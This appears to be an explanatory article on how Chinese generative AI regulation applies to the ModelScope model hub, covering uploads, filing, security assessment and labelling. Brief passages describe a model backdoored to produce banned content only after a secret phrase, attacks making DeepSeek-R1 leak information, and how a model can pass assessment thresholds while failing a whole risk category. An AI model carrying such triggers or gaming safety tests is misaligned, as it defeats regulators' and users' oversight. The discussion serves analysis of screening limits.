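# ModelScope's content rules and compliance with Chinese generative AI regulation

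## What ModelScope hosts and which Chinese rules apply

ModelScope (魔搭, or Moda, in Chinese) is a website where companies, universities and individuals publish artificial intelligence models for others to download, adapt and run. It is the largest site of its kind in China and the closest Chinese equivalent to the American platform Hugging Face. It also hosts datasets and working demos, and it runs some of the models on its own computers so that developers can use them over the internet.

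Chinese rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) mainly address services offered to the public. Much of what ModelScope hosts is stored files that produce nothing until someone runs them. The main rules can therefore apply to a model when it runs as a demo but not when it is offered as a download, and the party responsible for it can differ between the two cases.

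### Founders, operator and size

Alibaba started ModelScope in November 2022 with the Open Source Development Technology Committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, according to *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). That report, which ModelScope published, describes the site as open, neutral and non-profit. *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference* (2026), by the trade-promotion body CCPIT Nanjing, names only Alibaba's research institute, the DAMO Academy, as the launcher.

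Legal duties fall on a site's operator, who may not be its founder. Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud computing business, has presented ModelScope as its own. Utley and Yu (2024), writing for an Alibaba news site, announced the English-language version as a step by Alibaba Cloud to bring generative AI to more businesses. The claim to neutrality has some basis, since Alibaba's competitors Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all publish models there, but this does not make the site independent of Alibaba.

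In March 2026 ModelScope had more than 25 million users and held over 170,000 models and 30,000 Studios, which are hosted spaces for running demos. Dai and colleagues put the number of datasets at 26,000 in one passage and at nearly 30,000 in others. Utley and Yu counted over 5,000 models and 5 million developers in 2024. According to Alibaba Cloud figures in GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), the site grew from 70,000 models to 170,000 in the nine months after June 2025, or by more than 350 a day. Hugging Face is still far larger, with over 2 million models according to the research firm China Policy.

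### Four activities

ModelScope's API specification has separate groups of functions for models, datasets and Studios. Two newer groups cover "skills" and services built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets models call outside tools. Four activities matter most for regulation.

ModelScope's oldest service is the download of open weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Users can run a downloaded model on their own hardware, where ModelScope can't monitor its use. Many of the files are LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a larger model, for example to draw one character. Dou (2026) reported in *Hangzhou emerges as a hub for open-source AI innovation* that total model downloads had passed 100 million by April 2026.

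Datasets work the same way, except that a dataset cannot generate anything. It becomes relevant to content regulation when somebody trains a model on it.

A Studio is a program that runs on ModelScope's cloud. Visitors can try it in a browser without downloading anything, for example by typing a prompt into an image-generating Studio and getting a picture back. Control is split between the author, who supplies the code and chooses the software framework, base system image and hardware, and ModelScope, which deploys the program and keeps it running.

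In the fourth activity, ModelScope generates content itself. Its API-Inference service runs hosted models in response to requests from developers' software. In an undated post, ModelScope said that nearly 3,000 models were available this way and advertised 2,000 free calls a day. The models included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as well as image models and LoRAs that individual users had uploaded. Requests go to a ModelScope address and carry a ModelScope access token. ModelScope also decides which models to add, and it promised in the post to prioritize those that developers voted for.

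These differences matter legally because the Chinese rules attach most of their duties to providing a service. When someone downloads a model, ModelScope transfers a file and doesn't see the prompts or the output. With API-Inference, it receives every prompt and returns every answer, so it can screen both.

### The rules in order of date

The framework consists of one statute and four sets of rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, issued jointly with other government bodies.

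The algorithm recommendation provisions took effect in March 2022. They cover online services that use algorithms to show information to people in mainland China, and divide the algorithms into five types, including generation and synthesis. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, treats the provisions as the starting point of Chinese AI regulation. Later rules rely on the filing procedure they set up.

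The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the next set of rules, the deep synthesis provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022), on 25 November 2022, and they have been in force since 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the legal term for making text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes by algorithm. The examples in the provisions include question-and-answer dialogue as well as face swaps and cloned voices, so the rules also cover chatbots.

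China's main regulation on generative AI is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they have applied since 15 August. They govern generative AI services offered to the public, from training data to complaint handling.

The Cyberspace Administration of China then issued the labelling measures with *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), dated 7 March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September and require labels on AI-generated content, some visible to people and some embedded in the file. Under Article 2, they apply to service providers already covered by the three earlier instruments. Other articles add duties for platforms that spread such content.

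China's legislature amended the 2016 Cybersecurity Law for the first time in October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026 with higher fines for breaches of security duties, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2026). A new Article 20 on AI, quoted by Jin (2026) in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, says that the state supports research on algorithms, training data resources and computing power, and will strengthen ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets out state policy and gives a site such as ModelScope no specific task, so the site's duties under the law come from other articles.

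Regulators have since added narrower rules to these five. Measures on services that simulate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction took effect in July 2026, according to Xie and colleagues. A companion chatbot running in a Studio could fall under them. A voluntary national standard for open-source model platforms is also being drafted, and China Policy lists Alibaba Cloud among the drafters. Neither the deep synthesis provisions nor the Interim Measures has a category for a site that hosts other people's models, so for now ModelScope has to fit into roles that regulators designed for other businesses.

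### What the Interim Measures cover

Under the first paragraph of Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to the use of generative AI technology to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The third paragraph excludes companies, research and educational institutions, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or apply the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. The Measures therefore do not cover a university that trains a model for its own experiments or a company that uses one only among its staff.

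Under the middle paragraph, where the state has other rules for using generative AI services in news publishing, film production or artistic creation, those rules apply. Xie and colleagues summarise this as an exclusion for those fields, which is broader than the text. The Interim Measures still cover an image generator whose users are artists.

The test depends on where the public is, so a ModelScope service offered through an English-language page is still in scope if people in mainland China can use it. The test also requires a service that generates content, and a weights file on a server is not obviously one. Publishing weights alone therefore looks like development without a public service, which the third paragraph exempts. This is an interpretation, because the Interim Measures do not mention open weights. The third paragraph also lists organisations but not individuals, although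 an individual who offers no service would fall outside the first paragraph anyway.

The Interim Measures still affect weights and datasets indirectly. Article 7 requires service providers to use data and base models from lawful sources. Someone who builds a public chatbot on a model downloaded from ModelScope is therefore responsible for ensuring that the model came from a lawful source, even if the uploader had no duties under the Measures.

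### The legal roles

Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines a *service provider* as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including by providing a programming interface. A student who opens a chatbot to the public on ModelScope may therefore be a provider in the same sense as a large company. A business that supplies only the API and leaves the visible product to its customers is also a provider. The deep synthesis provisions define a provider more briefly, as whoever provides a deep synthesis service. Neither definition exempts non-profit or free services, so ModelScope's description of itself as non-profit does not affect whether it is a provider.

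API-Inference fits the definition closely. The remaining doubt is whether its users count as "public", a word Article 22 does not define. Where anyone may register, the case for treating developers testing prototypes as a professional audience rather than the public is weak. The CAC also expressly counted access through an interface as a way of providing the service.

Article 23 of the deep synthesis provisions defines a *technical supporter* as an organisation or individual that provides technical support for a deep synthesis service. The main open question for model hubs is how broadly this definition applies. Han Kun (2023) interprets it broadly, so that companies supplying the underlying model or algorithm are technical supporters and must file, as the companies with the consumer product must. Article 15 gives this reading some support. It requires a security assessment from providers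 and technical supporters who offer "models, templates and other tools" for certain purposes, including generating or editing faces and voices, so supplying a model can evidently be a form of technical support.

The definition of a technical supporter depends on there being a service to support. Model weights that nobody has yet built into a product don't support any service, and the uploader may never learn who uses them. Even on Han Kun's reading, the technical supporter is most naturally the model's developer, since ModelScope only passes the file on. The case for treating ModelScope as a technical supporter is stronger for Studios, where it supplies the computing environment for somebody else's live service. But if supplying computing power were enough, every cloud company in China would be a technical supporter of every AI application its customers run, and nothing in the provisions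 supports so broad a reading.

The Interim Measures define *users* as organisations and individuals who use a generative AI service to generate content. In the deep synthesis provisions, the term includes those who use such a service to make, copy, publish or spread information. Most of ModelScope's 25 million users are users in the everyday sense that they hold an account. A visitor who types a prompt into a Studio is a user in the legal sense, but uploading a model does not by itself make someone one.

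Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions covers *application distribution platforms*, giving app stores as the example without defining the term further. These platforms must review applications before listing them and check whether deep synthesis applications have the required assessment and filing. ModelScope is not an app store in the usual sense, but a Studio can be called an application much more easily than a raw weights file can, because it is a finished program that the public finds in a catalogue and opens with a click. Dou, writing in the *People's Daily*, described the products of the site's "innovation space" (a literal translation of the Chinese name for Studios) as AI applications.

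*Network operator* is the broadest role. The Cybersecurity Law has used the term since 2016 for owners and managers of networks and providers of network services. Whoever runs ModelScope is a network operator in everything it does there. Article 23 of the amended law, as reproduced in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)*, requires network operators to appoint a person responsible for security, protect the network against viruses and intrusion, back up and encrypt important data, and keep network logs for at least six months.

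One company can hold several of these roles at once. The table below matches the roles to ModelScope's four activities. "Settled" means the wording of the rule is enough to determine whether a role applies, and "inference" means the wording allows the match but doesn't require it.

| Activity | Role ModelScope may hold | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Network operator | Cybersecurity Law, definition of network operators | Settled |
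| Weights for download | None under the Interim Measures for the download alone | Interim Measures, Articles 2 and 22 | Inference, fairly strong |
| Weights for download | Technical supporter | Deep synthesis provisions, Articles 15 and 23 | Inference, weak; the model's developer fits better |
| Datasets for download | None specific to generative AI | Interim Measures, Articles 2 and 7 | Inference, strong |
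| Studios | Application distribution platform | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 13 | Inference; depends on whether a Studio is an "application" |
| Studios | Technical supporter | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 23 | Inference; depends on whether hosting is "technical support" |
| Studios | Service provider, alone or alongside the Studio's author | Interim Measures, Article 22 | Inference; the text has no rule for shared control |
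| Answering API calls | Service provider | Interim Measures, Articles 2 and 22 | Settled that API access counts; inference, strong, that registered developers are "the public" |

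## Uploading a model, dataset or demo: the user agreement and the checks

A registered user can publish a model on ModelScope with a few commands. ModelScope documents each step for developers but mentions no content review. It may still screen uploads without saying so, since publishing its screening methods would make them easier to evade.

### From account to publication

An uploader first registers an account and obtains an access token, a string that identifies the account to ModelScope's servers. China's Cybersecurity Law requires sites where people publish information to collect users' real identities, but ModelScope's technical documents don't describe how it collects them. The account details available through ModelScope's API are a username, nickname, description, picture and email address. PrboChat's *ModelScope*, a third-party setup guide, includes a step for linking an Alibaba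 Cloud account before using the API. That link could let ModelScope rely on Alibaba Cloud's identity checks, but the guide covers running models and doesn't mention uploads.

ModelScope (2026) documented the remaining steps in June for modelscope-hub, its official Python client. ModelScope released a newer version of the client on 24 November and still labels it "alpha", so details may change.

The uploader next creates a repository, the page and storage space for the files. The client requires only a name and a type, such as model, dataset or Studio. The licence, description and visibility setting are optional, and their defaults depend on the tool. Version 2 of SWIFT, ModelScope's toolkit for training and adapting models, makes new models public by default. According to Tessl's documentation, an upload function in ModelScope's general Python library makes the repository private by default.

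| Way of creating the repository | Default visibility | Default licence |
|---|---|---|
| Studio, through ModelScope's API | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Model, through SWIFT 2 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Model or dataset, through the general library's upload function | Private | No licence setting |
| Any type, through modelscope-hub | Optional setting, no default listed | Optional setting, no default listed |

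Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, change and sell the work. Uploaders who leave this default in place therefore offer broad rights that they may not have. The risk is greatest with LoRAs and other adapted models, because the original model may carry a stricter licence. ModelScope's API also allows models with no stated licence.

A model's README file, often called a model card, is the description on its page. OpenCSG, another Chinese model hub, recommends that a card cover intended uses, limits, training data, the training process and test results, and its template has a section on risks. Dai and colleagues write that open-source projects typically disclose this kind of information, including the composition of the training data. ModelScope's API does not require such disclosure, since it allows a model entry with no README.

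The visibility setting determines who can get the files. Besides public and private repositories, ModelScope has "gated" models and datasets, which users must apply to access, and datasets that require a login to download. A user can make their private Studio public with one settings request, which may bring the Studio under the Interim Measures. ModelScope does not explain whether the change triggers a new check.

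The last step is to send the files. By default, the client accepts up to 100,000 files per upload, each up to 100 gigabytes. SWIFT users can skip the manual steps, because SWIFT can send a model to ModelScope automatically during training, according to its documentation. This means a model can go online before anyone has looked at its page.

ModelScope also has to deploy a Studio by fetching the author's code, building the program and starting it. It lists ten states for a Studio, including "Building", "BuildFailed", "Running" and "Sleeping". None means that the Studio is waiting for approval or that ModelScope has blocked it for its content.

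### The user agreement and comparable terms

ModelScope's user agreement was not accessible for either modelscope.cn or the international site, modelscope.ai, so the clauses below come from other Chinese platforms. They show what an uploader may have to accept.

OpenCSG's *User Agreement* requires people to register before they use models or datasets, and to accept the agreement and a privacy policy when they register. They can log in with a password or a code sent to their phone. The agreement makes account holders legally responsible for everything done under their account, so someone who shares an account with colleagues is responsible for what those colleagues upload.

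Tianyi Cloud, China Telecom's cloud business, runs a service for sharing software images, which are packaged computing environments. The service's terms, which took effect in July 2024, define user content to include models, algorithms and data, whether the user publishes them or only stores them. Users keep their intellectual property but grant the platform a worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to host, copy, display and distribute the content, and to pass those rights on to others. Because the licence is irrevocable, deleting a file does not end the platform's rights to it. This licence is separate from the one that the uploader chooses for the public.

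Under Alibaba Cloud's *Product Service Agreement*, customers contract with Alibaba Cloud Computing Co., Ltd. for services shown on its Chinese website. On the international website, the contracting company depends on the customer's location, and one of the possible companies is in Singapore. ModelScope may also use different contracting companies for its Chinese and international sites, but its links to Alibaba Cloud don't prove that either Alibaba Cloud agreement covers it.

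The documented differences between modelscope.cn and modelscope.ai are technical. Each site has its own page for access tokens, and ModelScope's client connects to the Chinese site by default. The client's documentation does not cover whether an upload to one site also appears on the other, or whether the same content rules apply to both.

User agreements also change as the law changes. Sugon's computing subsidiary, which operates a Chinese supercomputing platform, lists six versions of its user agreement since January 2024. On 8 September 2025, a week after the national labelling measures took effect, one version added rules on labelling AI-generated content. Another changed the contracting company in January 2026. An uploader in a dispute would therefore need to know which version applied on the day of the upload.

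### What ModelScope documents about review

ModelScope does not explain in its API specification, client documentation or April 2026 report what it checks before and after publication, or whether software or staff do the checking. GitCode, another Chinese hub, is more open. Under the rules in its *Pre-release Status*, a model stays in a pre-release state if its README has fewer than 200 words or is the unchanged template, if the uploader has supplied only configuration files, or if the project is named "test". These rules catch unfinished pages, but a model made to produce illegal images would pass them if it had a long enough description.

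ModelScope's API has a field that records whether ModelScope has tested and verified a Model Context Protocol service that it hosts. Models, datasets and Studios have no such field, so a developer who looks up a model through the API can't tell whether anyone has examined it.

Dai and colleagues devote a chapter of the April 2026 report to safety. They describe an automated framework for testing how safe a model is and a set of guardrail models, which check an AI system's inputs or outputs and flag or block unsafe content. They present both as tools for developers, who can use the framework to assess a model and the guardrails to protect a commercial product. ModelScope could run the same tools on new uploads, but they do not mention that it does.

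The report relies instead on scrutiny by many users after release. One of its examples is DeepSeek-R1, which outside security teams tested soon after it came out. The firm HiddenLayer and others found that certain attacks could make the model leak information, including through its written-out reasoning. This supports the argument, because testers who can download a model can examine it more thoroughly. Wiz Research's discovery of an exposed DeepSeek database, also part of the example, supports it less, because the fault was in the company's own systems and testing the weights would not have revealed it.

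Dai and colleagues also cite OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After its users ran into deleted files, hijacked administrator rights and malicious commands from unverified plug-ins, its developers responded with tighter isolation and command filtering.

Both examples are famous projects that attracted many testers, but a LoRA from an unknown user may attract none. In ModelScope's own survey of more than 10,000 users, only 6.9% said they build applications for safety governance.

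### Why weights are harder to screen than text or images

A moderator can look at an uploaded picture or text, and software can compare it with banned material. A model's weights, however, show no content until someone runs the model. A sample entry in ModelScope's API specification has 30.5 billion parameters in a 61-gigabyte file, and no single parameter corresponds to a banned sentence or image that a moderator could find and remove.

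Some automatic checks examine the file itself. A host can compute a file's hash, a short fingerprint, and compare it with the hashes of files it has banned. However, anyone can change the hash by saving the model at a different numerical precision, which barely affects what it generates. ModelScope's client uses hashes to confirm that downloads arrive intact. A host can also scan for malicious code, which some older model formats can carry. This scan protects the downloader's computer but doesn't check the model's output.

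The card and sample outputs are the easiest parts to moderate because they are ordinary text and images. Checking them can catch a LoRA that its author openly advertises as a way to make fake pictures of a real person, but it will miss the same LoRA if the author gives it a neutral name and harmless samples.

Examining training data can reveal more, and the host can do this directly when someone uploads a dataset. For a model, the host depends on the uploader to supply the data and cannot easily confirm that the model learned only from those files. Even a model trained on harmless data may produce harmful output, because models can combine things they learned separately. An image model trained on portraits of a politician and on war photographs may be able to place the politician in a battle that never happened.

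The most direct check is to run the model and examine what it generates, but the result depends heavily on the prompts. If a model produces banned content for one in 10,000 prompts of the kind a tester uses, a test with 1,000 random prompts would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If the author has trained the model to produce such content only after a secret phrase, random prompts will almost never reveal it.

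Testing also takes a lot of resources at ModelScope's size. ModelScope gets more than 350 new models a day, so testing each with 1,000 prompts would produce over 350,000 outputs a day to judge. Each model needs suitable software and hardware to run. A LoRA also has to run with the model it was made for, and its effect can change with the strength setting or when a user combines it with other LoRAs.

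Even with a reliable test, a host that rejected every model capable of producing banned content would lose much of its catalogue, because many general-purpose models can produce it if a user tries hard enough. The host needs some way to separate models built for a banned use from models that a user could misuse, and the author's stated purpose is weak evidence of which kind a model is.

Authors can add files to a repository after it has been checked, so an approval covers only the version that the host examined. The model behind a Studio may not be on ModelScope. The Studio's code can send prompts to an outside service, using API keys or other secret values that ModelScope lets authors store. A reviewer who reads the code can find this connection but can't inspect the outside model, which the service can replace without any change to the Studio.

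## Offering a model to the public: filing, security assessment and labels

Listing a model on ModelScope does not authorise anyone to run it as a public service in mainland China. Providers of most public services must file with the CAC, test the model and label what it generates. The provider may be the uploader, ModelScope or a company unconnected to either.

### Which services must file

Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had already used this phrase in the *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018). Li and Xu's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* quotes the definition, which covers forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming,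 information sharing and mini-programs, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

The CAC has read this more broadly than its literal wording, which describes a social network better than an image generator whose pictures only one visitor sees. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise concluded from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 that model filing generally applied to all public-facing generative AI, including image generators and services reached through an API. Some industry insiders said filing had even extended to products meant only for businesses. The interviews are more than two years old, but the number of filed services has since grown more than sixfold, which fits a broad reading.

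The definition has no minimum number of users, so having only ten visitors a day doesn't exempt a Studio from Article 17. By contrast, the July 2026 measures on emotional companions require a security assessment when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other triggers, according to Xie and colleagues.

### Algorithm filing, model filing and registration

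Article 17 mentions algorithm filing and a security assessment. In practice, regulators have added a separate and much harder review of generative models, which Chinese lawyers call the second half of a "dual registration system". Applications that call a model somebody else has filed can use a lighter procedure. The table draws on the Guangzhou city government's guide for applicants and the CAC's latest notice.

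| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Providers of services that meet the Article 17 test; technical supporters under the deep synthesis provisions | Providers offering their own generative model to the public | Providers whose application directly calls a filed model |
| Where | The CAC's online filing system | Provincial CAC office, which passes the application to the national CAC | Local CAC office |
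| When | Within ten working days of starting the service | Before launch | Before launch |
| Main documents | Letter of commitment, account of security responsibilities, self-assessment, text for publication | Filing form, security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, annotation rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Largely the same, without the security assessment report |
| What to display | Filing number and a link to the published information | Model name and filing number | Name and number of the filed model, or the application's own launch number |

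Algorithm filing is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise. The applicant first files its own details and then the algorithm's, including a public explanation of how the algorithm works and what it is for. One company may file the same model twice. Baidu, for example, filed ERNIE once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and once as a technical supporter, for its business products.

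To file a model, the applicant supplies two kinds of test account, one with its moderation rules switched on and one with them off, so officials can see what the model generates without filtering. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the applicant changes it and submits it again. Once the model passes, the national CAC does its own review and issues a number. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

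Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The procedure in the Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, since an applicant gets no number until both levels of the CAC have approved the model.

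At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 1,112 and 731 by 31 August 2026, and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reported 1,245 and 955 by 31 October. New filings had outnumbered new registrations in 2025, but in the first ten months of 2026 there were 520 new registrations, for applications built on models already on the register, and 497 new filings.

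The same notice requires applications already online to show, in a prominent place or on the product's details page, which filed or registered service they use. For a Studio, the natural place is its ModelScope page.

### What the security assessment tests

Applicants for model filing first worked from TC260-003 (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in English), which China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud helped draft both. The new standard is formally voluntary, but according to its introduction it supports filing, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

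Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, sex or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
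- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and control over their likeness
- two failures in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance, where answers may be inaccurate or useless

The assessment starts with training data. Before collecting data from a source, the provider must sample it and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or harmful information. The provider samples again after collection and then filters all the data. An open-source dataset counts as a source, so these checks apply to anyone who trains a public service on a dataset downloaded from ModelScope. The provider must also comply with the dataset's licence.

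The provider also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, with 200 or more for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 or more for each kind of discrimination. The standard recommends updating the list weekly and the test questions monthly. It sets these minimums for the tests themselves:

| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
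| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Generated content, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Generated content, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

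Because of the last test, a provider cannot pass the assessment by making the model refuse everything that sounds political. The test's questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects.

A model can meet these thresholds and still have a serious gap in its protection. If a provider includes the minimum 50 questions on ethnic hatred in its bank of 2,000, and the model fails all 50 but passes everything else, a random draw of 1,000 questions will contain about 25 of the 50. The model then scores about 97.5%, above the required 90%. The refusal test may not reveal this gap either. If a bank of 500 includes the minimum 20 questions on ethnic hatred, a draw of 300 will contain about 12. A model that answers all 12 and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96%, which still passes. The officials' own tests may find the gap, but the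 CAC does not publish their contents.

Most of the figures are unchanged from 2024, but two changes matter to applicants. TC260-003 required 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, whereas a model trained on both text and images now needs 8,000. The new standard also moves most of the test numbers to an annex of reference methods, but keeps the 90% pass rate for generated content in the main text. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard and commented in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given the competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release models.

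### Whether the base model must be filed

Under section 6(a) of TC260-003, a provider that built its service on another party's foundation model had to use one already filed with the authorities. GB/T 45654-2025 has no such clause and only recommends that the provider disclose which base model it uses. An assessor may leave that item out.

A provider using an unfiled base model has to go through model filing itself, because registration is open only to applications that directly call a filed model. Article 7 of the Interim Measures also requires the base model to come from a lawful source. The measures do not define "lawful source". A regulator could read the term as excluding unfiled models, though the more natural reading concerns how the provider obtained the model and under what licence.

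### Labels on generated content

The 2025 labelling measures apply to whoever runs the generating service, including a demo or an API. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day, sets out the technical methods for two kinds of label.

A visible label uses text, sound or a graphic to tell people that AI made the content. A hidden label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture or recording. According to Xie and colleagues, the hidden label must include the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content.

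An image Studio therefore has to put a visible label on each picture and a hidden one in the file's metadata before the visitor saves it. Many demos return the model's raw output, so the author has to add code for this. An API operator has less control over what people see, because the customer's software displays the picture, but the operator can still put both labels in the file it returns. A screenshot or a conversion to another format may remove the hidden label.

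Someone who only publishes weights generates nothing and has nothing to label. The duty falls on whoever later offers the model as a service.

### One image model offered in three ways

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou downloads an open Chinese image model, which its maker has filed, and fine-tunes it on drawings in a particular style. The developer's obligations then depend on how other people get access to the fine-tuned model.

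If a developer publishes only a model's weights, the most natural reading is that there is no service provider yet and the developer doesn't need to file anything. If another company puts the model into a public app, that company becomes the provider and must apply. The developer still faces a small risk under the deep synthesis provisions, because on Han Kun's broad reading it could become a technical supporter of that app and need an algorithm filing.

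A developer who opens a public Studio for image generation offers the service to anyone with a browser and is most likely the service provider, possibly together with ModelScope. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a similar case in Hangzhou, involving a platform that let users generate images with LoRAs. The court treated the operator as a generative AI service provider, partly because it had adapted an open model for specific uses and served end users directly.

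The Studio needs an algorithm filing and probably a model filing. Registration would be easier, but it covers applications that directly call a filed model, and the developer has fine-tuned the model. *China's AI Landscape*, an explainer on the public registers, supports this distinction by grouping fine-tuned open models with newly developed ones, and unmodified models with applications that use an API. If the developer used the original filed model instead, registration should be enough.

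Individuals can be service providers under the Interim Measures, but the Guangzhou guide is written for applicants that are companies or institutions. TC260-003 also required signatures from an organisation's legal representative and from the managers responsible for security and legal matters. A hobbyist may therefore have a duty to file but no obvious way to do so, a problem they can avoid by keeping the Studio private.

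Few Studio authors seem to file or register. ModelScope had 30,000 Studios in March 2026, while China had 2,200 filed services and registered applications in October. Even if all of these were Studios, more than nine in ten Studios would have no filing or registration of their own. Some Studios don't need one because they are private or generate no content. For the rest, the most likely explanation is that authors ignore the requirement and regulators concentrate on larger services.

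A developer that runs its model and sells API access to the public is the provider and needs both an algorithm filing and a model filing. GB/T 45654-2025 also requires the API's documentation to describe its intended users and uses, its limitations, the model behind it and the personal information it collects. A customer who builds a public app that calls the filed API directly can use the registration procedure. Selling only to a few businesses under contract may fall outside the measures, although accounts Bit Wise collected suggest regulators don't always accept this.

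If ModelScope runs the developer's weights through API-Inference instead, ModelScope is the more natural provider.

### The same Studio with an unfiled foreign model

If the developer had started from a foreign image model that nobody had filed in China, the developer could not register the Studio, even without changing the model. The developer would need a full model filing, which the current standard no longer rules out.

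The training data would be a bigger difficulty. The standard covers the data used for both the original training and fine-tuning, and the developer has only the fine-tuning data. The maker of a filed Chinese model has already put its data through an assessment, but a foreign maker may have disclosed too little for anyone in China to take the required samples.

Regulators have also been suspicious of foreign services. Han Kun reported that in July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, telling their developers that they lacked the necessary licences. China Policy describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as prohibited. Those are closed services that run abroad, whereas prompts to a downloaded model do not leave the country. Covington (2023) noted that leading Chinese cloud companies were offering foreign open-source models to local developers while app stores were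 removing apps that relied on foreign services.

Peking University's registration form for AI projects still asks whether a fine-tuned model's base came from China or abroad and whether it has a filing number. The form allows "no" as an answer. A Studio based on an unfiled foreign model is therefore not clearly illegal, but its author would have a harder time applying and be less sure that the CAC would accept the application.

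### Whether publishing weights alone requires a filing

Releasing open weights arguably falls outside Article 17, because that article covers only services and Article 2 exempts development without offering a service to the public. The drafting history also supports this reading. The CAC's April 2023 draft had no such exemption, and Han Kun wrote that adding it after public comments greatly reduced the burden on companies at the development stage. Han Kun's commentary does not discuss open weights, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

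The best counterargument is that a service can require filing even when its model runs on the user's device. The CAC counted three services with models that run on phones among the 133 that completed filing in September and October 2026. GB/T 45654-2025 also defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive interface, an API or other forms, which could include downloads.

But the standard's rules for these services depend on a continuing link between provider and user. The provider has to activate the service through an official channel, send security updates and include a module that screens the output and keeps logs. Someone who uploads weights to ModelScope could not meet these requirements, because they have no such link with the people who download them. The comparison better fits a developer who packages the model as a finished app.

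Current policy debate also suggests that open weights are not yet subject to filing. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes legal scholar Chen Bing's proposal to require filing for basic open-source technology, require security assessments for frontier technology, and keep the most sensitive technology largely closed. Cheung and Wang report that such ideas have support among scholars but have not become law. If publishing weights already required filing, the lowest tier of Chen's proposal would add little.

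Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, but has so far chosen not to. The behaviour of large developers is weaker evidence of whether released weights need a filing, because companies such as Moonshot AI also offer their models as services and might file for that reason.

An uploader who publishes only weights probably does not have to file under the current rules. This is less certain for an uploader who also offers a hosted demo, a ready-made app or paid access, since each of these can itself be a service.

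### A filing number and a ModelScope page are separate things

A filing covers a service offered by a named provider, while a ModelScope page holds a set of files. The CAC does not require a filed model to be open, so a company can file a service without publishing its model. ModelScope also hosts 170,000 models, far more than the 1,245 filed services, and many uploaders have never offered a service to the public.

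A file on ModelScope may have the same name as the model in a provider's own service but be an older version, a smaller one or somebody's modified copy. Even an identical file lacks the keyword filters and other safeguards that the provider put around the model in that service.

A developer who wants to rely on somebody else's filing should look for the service in the CAC's published list and check that the provider, model name and filing number match. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so if a service is missing, the model may have failed its tests, its application may still be pending, or its maker may never have applied.

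## Acting as host: checks, removal and liability

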